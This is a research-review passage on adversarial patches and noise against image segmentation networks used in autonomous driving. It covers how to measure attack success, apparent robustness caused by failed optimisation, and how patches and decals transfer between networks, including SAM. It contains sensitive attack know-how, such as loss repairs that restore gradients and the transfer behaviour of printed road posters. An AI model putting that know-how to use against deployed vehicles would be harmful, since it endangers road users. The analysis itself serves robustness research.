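The noise that Arnab and colleagues made kept about half of its effect on IoU after compression or blur, while Kurakin and colleagues found that such changes could destroy most iterative attacks on a classifier. This doesn't show that attacks on segmentation survive better, because an attack on a classifier counts as a complete failure once the true class recovers just enough to win, even if much of the disturbance remains.

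Averaging over classes can also hide a missing pedestrian. Suppose a network has a pedestrian IoU of 0.76 on ten images, each with one pedestrian of the same size, and a patch makes one of them disappear. The class loses a tenth of its correct pixels, so its IoU falls to 0.684. Averaged over the 19 Cityscapes classes, this lowers mIoU by 0.076 / 19, or 0.004, which is too small to show reliably in a table with two decimals. A classifier that failed on one of the ten images because of a patch would lose ten points of accuracy.

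Background pixels distort pixel accuracy under attack as well. When Halmosi and colleagues attacked a PSPNet trained only on SegPGD images, the model still labelled 46.15% of all PASCAL VOC pixels correctly, but only 9.06% of non-background pixels.

Success rates make segmentation look more like classification, but they hide how much the IoU changed. In the single-view tests of Shrestha and colleagues, the printable and unrestricted patches both had a success rate of 1.000, although the unrestricted patches lowered IoU by a third more. The loss that counted only pixels outside the decal had a success rate of 0.019 because a few vehicles fell below the threshold, even though it raised the vehicles' IoU by 0.031 on average.

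Even two mIoU figures may measure different things. The Pisa group compares the network's prediction on the attacked image with hand-made labels over the whole image. Nakka and Salzmann compare it with the network's own clean prediction, and only in the region they want to change. *Towards Robust Semantic Segmentation against Patch-based Attack via Attention Refinement* (2024) compares it with the labels the attacker wanted, so a higher mIoU means a more successful attack.

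To compare classification and segmentation fairly, an experimenter would give a classifier and a segmentation network the same photographs of printed patches. The experimenter would score both by the same rule, such as whether the network still recognises a particular object, and subtract the result for a control patch.

### Is segmentation inherently robust?

Some researchers have concluded that segmentation networks are harder to fool. *Carpet-bombing patch* says the first paper on real-world patches against segmentation showed that these networks are "not easily corruptible", unlike classifiers and detectors. Sehwag describes segmentation networks as highly robust to non-local perturbations.

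There are good reasons to think segmentation is harder to attack than classification. An attacker who wants to ruin a label map has to change at least 100,000 decisions in one image, as Croce and colleagues point out, but only one to fool a classifier. Segmentation networks also lack global pooling at the end, so an error in one place does not automatically spread to the rest of the image. In most of the simulated billboard tests, patches optimised with full knowledge of the network barely lowered the average score. A car whose network mislabels the pavement beside a poster may still have correct labels for the road ahead.

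The number of per-pixel decisions makes an attack harder to optimise, but it doesn't make the network more robust. In tests by Halmosi and colleagues, full-image noise reduced the mIoU of every normally trained network to 0.00%. Segmentation networks can therefore be called robust to patches at most, and PSPNet and PSANet are clearly not robust even to those.

A weak attack can also make a vulnerable network look robust, as it did with several of the defended networks. This may also be why DeepLabV3+ kept 22.3% of its labels in Sehwag's test, since he used a single attack with 100 iterations.

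Shrestha and colleagues nearly made this mistake with a simulated decal. They attacked two segmentation networks with the same decoder but different backbones. ConvNeXt-T uses convolutions, while Swin-T uses attention within small windows, which weighs the features in each window against one another. The attacker had full access to both networks. Over 3,000 steps, the loss the attack was meant to lower fell by 12% for ConvNeXt-T but rose by 8% for Swin-T. The Swin-T decal succeeded in 0.5% of attackable views, compared with 0.3% for the ordinary cargo design, so Swin-T appeared immune.

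The attack's loss is a likely explanation. It uses the probability p of the vehicle class, and its gradient with respect to the network's raw vehicle score contains the factor p(1 − p), which shrinks as the network becomes more confident. Confidence can be measured by the log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), which for the typical vehicle pixel outside the decal was 4.6 in SegFormer-B0 and 8.2 in Swin-T. These values give factors of about 0.01 and 0.0003, so the factor was roughly 36 times smaller in Swin-T, leaving the optimisation a much weaker gradient to follow. Rounding in the software also reduced the gradient to zero for some of the pixels classified most confidently.

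The researchers replaced the probability in the loss with the log-odds, so that every vehicle pixel still above the threshold gets the same gradient at the network's output. They also changed how the optimisation chooses printable colours, giving each colour a separate score in each region of the design. Then they repeated both attacks.

| Backbone | Success rate, original attack | Success rate, repaired attack | Cargo design | Success beyond the cargo design, original → repaired |
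|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T | 0.125 | 0.162 | 0.010 | 0.115 → 0.152 |
| Swin-T | 0.005 | 0.059 | 0.003 | 0.002 → 0.056 |

Swin-T seemed immune mostly because the optimisation had failed. The researchers made both fixes at once, so it is unclear which mattered more. On SegFormer-B0, whose predictions were less confident, changing the loss had made no clear difference. Swin-T still looks harder to attack than ConvNeXt-T, because the net success rate of attacks against it was a little over a third of the rate against ConvNeXt-T, but each figure comes from one run.

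However, a poor optimiser does not explain every weak patch. On SegFormer-B0, the original loss removed nearly the whole vehicle when the patch had to work on only one view. The universal decal's limited effect on this model is therefore better evidence of a real difficulty than Swin-T's near-zero score was. The difficulty is finding one pattern that works across many views, and a better method of optimising universal patches might still reduce it.

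## Does a printed attack work on networks it was not optimised against?

In most of the tests described so far, the attacker had access to the target network's gradients. Someone who puts up a poster beside a road seldom does, and cars with different networks will pass the same poster. The attacker therefore has to optimise the pattern against an available network and hope that it also works on the networks in the cars. The attack loses some of its effect in this transfer, beyond what it loses in printing and photographing.

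A search found no study that printed a patch made for one segmentation network and tested photographs of it on another. In digital and simulated tests, almost none of the attack's effect transferred to other networks in one study, while roughly half did in another.

### Measuring the two losses separately

To separate the losses, an experimenter needs four results from the same target network. In the table's hypothetical example, each figure is the drop in mIoU beyond the drop the control patch causes.

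| | Patch made for the target network | Patch made for another network |
|---|---|---|
| Digital | 0.30 | 0.06 |
| Printed | 0.12 | not yet measured |

fraction kept after printing = 0.12 / 0.30 = 40%

fraction kept after transfer = 0.06 / 0.30 = 20%

If the two losses were independent, the printed patch made for another network would keep 40% of 20%, or 8%, of its effect, a drop of 0.024. They may not be independent, because printing mostly removes fine detail, and if that detail only worked on the original network, losing it would hardly matter on a different one. The fourth result therefore has to be measured in an experiment.

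*Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025) measures how much of a patch's effect on object detectors is lost through printing alone. With digital patches, the average confidence of YOLOv3 fell from 0.96 to 0.55 and that of Faster R-CNN from 0.98 to 0.77. With the same patches printed, the averages were 0.88 and 0.93, so 20% and 24% of the drop remained. These drops are measured against clean images and not against a control, so the optimised pattern may have caused only part of them.

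That paper calls its result a failure of transferability, although no patch had to work on a new network. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* uses the word for both transfer to print and transfer to unseen networks. It reports that its patches succeeded in print, and that patches optimised on two detectors together did substantial damage to unseen detectors. Neither finding implies that a printed patch fooled an unseen detector.

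### Seven patches on seven networks

The most complete test of patch transfer in segmentation is digital. In *Cross-Model Transferability of Adversarial Patches in Real-time Segmentation for Autonomous Driving*, Shekhar and colleagues made one patch for each of seven networks and tried every patch on every network. Six are real-time convolutional networks (ICNet, three sizes of PIDNet and two versions of BiSeNet). The seventh, SegFormer, is a transformer, which uses attention to relate distant parts of the image.

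Each patch measured 200 × 200 pixels, about 2% of a Cityscapes frame, and always sat at the centre. The loss counted only pixels that the network still labelled correctly. Shekhar and colleagues optimised the patches on 2,975 training images and tested them on the separate validation images. The table gives the resulting mIoU.

| Target network | Random patch | Patch made for this network | Most damaging of the other six patches |
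|---|---|---|---|
| PIDNet-L | 0.8996 | 0.7914 | 0.8982 |
| PIDNet-M | 0.8619 | 0.7316 | 0.8613 |
| PIDNet-S | 0.8652 | 0.7791 | 0.8629 |
| ICNet | 0.6555 | 0.6204 | 0.6538 |
| BiSeNetV1 | 0.7110 | 0.6505 | 0.7115 |
| BiSeNetV2 | 0.6844 | 0.2991 | 0.6844 |
| SegFormer | 0.8118 | 0.4491 | 0.8097 |

On average, a patch lowered the mIoU of the network it was optimised against by 0.167 more than the random patch did. On other networks, the difference was only 0.0003, about 0.2% as large. Even the three PIDNets, which share a design, were barely affected by one another's patches. In 13 of the 42 pairings, the optimised patch did slightly less damage than the random one.

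Some of the patches had little effect even on the networks they were optimised against, so their failure to transfer is weak evidence about transfer. The ICNet patch lowered ICNet's score by only 0.035, whereas the Pisa group's EOT patch of similar area lowered it by 0.12. But the patches for BiSeNetV2 and SegFormer were strong on their own networks, and they did not transfer either.

The method may also have made transfer harder. Shekhar and colleagues describe it as a form of EOT, but they resized, cropped and flipped only the street scene, then pasted the patch on unchanged. They argue that the attack should work in its standard form whatever the camera does to the scene. However, a real camera changes the patch too. Because they optimised the patches without such changes, the patches may depend on precise pixel patterns that suit only one network.

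The study gives results by class only for the three PIDNets, each attacked with its own patch. On PIDNet-L and PIDNet-S, road and sidewalk were the classes affected most, though road recovered slightly on PIDNet-L late in the optimisation. Both classes were affected less on PIDNet-M. Vegetation was affected little, and sky hardly at all. Shekhar and colleagues suggest that sky is a simple class, but its distance from the patch may also explain the result, because the patch sat in the middle of the frame and mostly affected nearby labels in the convolutional networks. In an example image, SegFormer's patch had effects much further away and changed the labels of parts of the sky and vegetation to building.

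### Does full-image noise transfer better?

An early test gave a less extreme result. In 2018, Sehwag made full-image noise for PSPNet and DeepLabV3+ on 20 Cityscapes images, then swapped the noisy images between the networks. PSPNet kept 83.17% of its original labels under the noise made for DeepLabV3+, compared with 3.43% under its own. DeepLabV3+ kept 85.17% under PSPNet's noise and 22.3% under its own. Noise made for the other network changed a little under a fifth as many labels as a network's own noise, even though both networks share a ResNet-101 backbone.

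The universal noise of Metzen and colleagues did far more damage to an unseen PSPNet. They optimised a single pattern on thousands of images, whereas Sehwag made new noise for each image. A pattern that cannot depend on the details of one image may also depend less on the details of one network. But Shekhar and colleagues optimised their patches on the same number of images, so using many images cannot be enough by itself to make an attack work on other networks.

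According to *SegTrans*, digital attacks often transfer poorly because segmentation networks use an object's surroundings to correct errors in its labels, and because the attacks rely too heavily on the features of the network used to make them.

### A decal that worked better on an unseen network

Shrestha and colleagues appear to show the opposite with simulated decals. They took the decal optimised against SegFormer-B0 and a detector, and tested it on five other segmentation networks that have a fixed list of classes. The table gives the results for the decal with measured printer colours, and for the ordinary cargo design as a control. The success rates count only views where the network found the vehicle in the clean image, and the last column shows how often it did.

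| Network | Access | Success rate, decal | Success rate, control | Vehicle found when clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLabv3-R101 | transfer | 0.768 | 0.173 | 27% |
| FCN-R50 | transfer | 0.193 | 0.012 | 85–88% |
| SegFormer-B0 | white-box | 0.127 | 0.001 | 71% |
| UPerNet-ConvNeXt-T | transfer | 0.058 | 0.010 | 82% |
| UPerNet-Swin-T | transfer | 0.039 | 0.003 | 74% |
| SegFormer-B2 | transfer | 0.017 | 0.000 | 85–88% |

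DeepLabv3 failed six times as often as the network the attacker had optimised against. In their limitations section, Shrestha and colleagues warn that this result is not comparable with the others, because DeepLabv3 detected the vehicle in so few clean views. Its failure rate covers only those views, a quarter of the total.

Counting every view gives a fairer comparison. Across all views, the decal hid the vehicle more often than the control did, by about 16 percentage points for DeepLabv3, 15 to 16 for FCN-R50 and 9 for SegFormer-B0. The decal still affected the two unseen networks more than SegFormer-B0, the network it was optimised against, but DeepLabv3 no longer stands out. A network that misses most vehicles probably barely detects many of the others, so a small disturbance can push them below the threshold. The control's success rate of 0.173 fits that explanation.

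Some of this success may come from covering part of the vehicle, which an opaque sheet does whichever network its pattern was optimised against. A plain grey square also hid some vehicles from SegFormer-B0. Shrestha and colleagues do not report the grey square's effect on DeepLabv3 or FCN-R50, so it is unclear how much of those networks' failure comes from the optimised pattern.

The two UPerNet networks, ConvNeXt-T and Swin-T, provide a better test of transfer. Shrestha and colleagues used their repaired attack to make a decal for each network, then tested each decal on both. The table shows the success rate beyond the cargo design.

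| Decal made for | Tested on ConvNeXt-T | Tested on Swin-T |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T | 0.152 | 0.032 |
| Swin-T | 0.060 | 0.056 |

On ConvNeXt-T, a decal optimised against another network had 39% of the effect of ConvNeXt-T's own decal (0.060 vs 0.152). On Swin-T, the figure was 57% (0.032 vs 0.056). Both percentages compare two decals on the same target network. Comparing one decal's effect across networks would be misleading because Swin-T is harder to attack, and even the decal optimised against it did slightly more damage to ConvNeXt-T. Each figure comes from a single run.

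These fractions are hundreds of times larger than the 0.2% for the street patches. The most likely reason is that the decal covers part of the object it has to hide, which already helps, while a street patch must change the labels of pixels around it. The decals also consist of broad shapes in a few colours, which may work on more networks than patterns optimised pixel by pixel. Similar architecture does not explain the difference, since the PIDNet patches did not transfer to other PIDNet models and the SegFormer-B0 decal barely affected SegFormer-B2.

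An attacker may also know only part of the target network. *Carpet-bombing patch* targets the features that a network's encoder extracts from the image, without using the task that the rest of the network performs. It reports that such a patch fooled networks for several tasks about as well as an attack that used the task. This would help an attacker who correctly guesses that a company built its network on a public encoder.

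### Segmenters that take a prompt

Newer segmenters have no fixed list of classes. The user prompts the network with a point, a box or some words to indicate what to find, and the network returns a mask of it. The attacker therefore has to guess the prompt as well as the network.

CLIPSeg is the only network in the simulated decal test that takes a text prompt. With the prompt "a car", the measured-colour decal succeeded in 0.433 of views and the cargo design in 0.326. With "a parked car", the rates were 0.421 and 0.370. The optimised pattern therefore added only 0.106 and 0.051 over the cargo design, and the decal's raw success rates are about four and eight times those gains. A third prompt, "a vehicle seen from above", gave no result because CLIPSeg did not find the vehicle well enough in any clean view.

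Most other work concerns the Segment Anything Model (SAM) and its successors, and the tests found are all digital. *Robust SAM* (2025) states that earlier attacks transferred poorly between types of prompt, and describes an attack on SAM and SAM 2 that transfers better. *Vanish into Thin Air* (2025) presents a universal attack on SAM 2 meant to work across prompts. *Universal Cross-Prompt Adversarial Attacks on Promptable Concept Segmentation* (2026) attacks SAM3, which also accepts text prompts. It optimises over points, boxes and text together, and concentrates on the prompts of each type that are hardest to attack.

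Transfer to a different network has received less attention. *SAM Encoder Breach by Adversarial Simplicial Complex Triggers Downstream Model Failures* (2025) says that researchers had barely tested earlier attacks on SAM's encoder against models built from it. In *Universal Concept Disruption for SAM3 Image Segmentation* (2026), noise optimised on SAM3 transferred strongly to SAM3.1 without further optimisation. This is an easy case because the two versions share an interface and predict in much the same way.

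The same paper tested SAM3 on video and found that noise in the first frames could affect later, clean frames through the network's memory. If a printed patch had this effect, it might cause errors after it had left the camera's view, but nobody appears to have tested this.

### Printed tests so far

The printed segmentation tests do not show whether an attack transfers to another network. The Pisa group made its poster for ICNet and scored it on the same network. Kontár and Horváth do not describe a test of their cylinder patch on a second network. Shrestha and colleagues tried to segment their photographs with SegFormer-B0, the network they had attacked, so even a usable result would not have shown transfer.

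*SwitchPatch* (Jiang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a patch that changes its effect when a trigger appears, such as a traffic cone beside a road sign. In white-box digital tests on the segmentation networks DeepLabV3, SegFormer and SETR, it produced the intended labels both with and without the trigger in 88% to 96% of cases. Jiang and colleagues also printed patches and filmed them from a small ground vehicle, but they tested these on object detection, classification and depth estimation, not segmentation.

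Jiang and colleagues' depth results are a useful comparison because a depth network also makes a prediction for every pixel. The researchers counted a patch as successful only if it did nothing in normal light, made an object seem further away under one coloured light, and made it seem nearer under another. In simulation, patches succeeded 70% of the time on average against the network they were made for and 4% against the other three. Individual effects transferred more often, in up to 44% of cases.

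*A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision* (2022) noted that there was little research on physical attacks against segmentation. Testing transfer after printing would take little work, because it needs no new poster. The Pisa group could run BiSeNet and DDRNet on the frames it recorded of the optimised and random posters, if those networks segment the local streets well enough.
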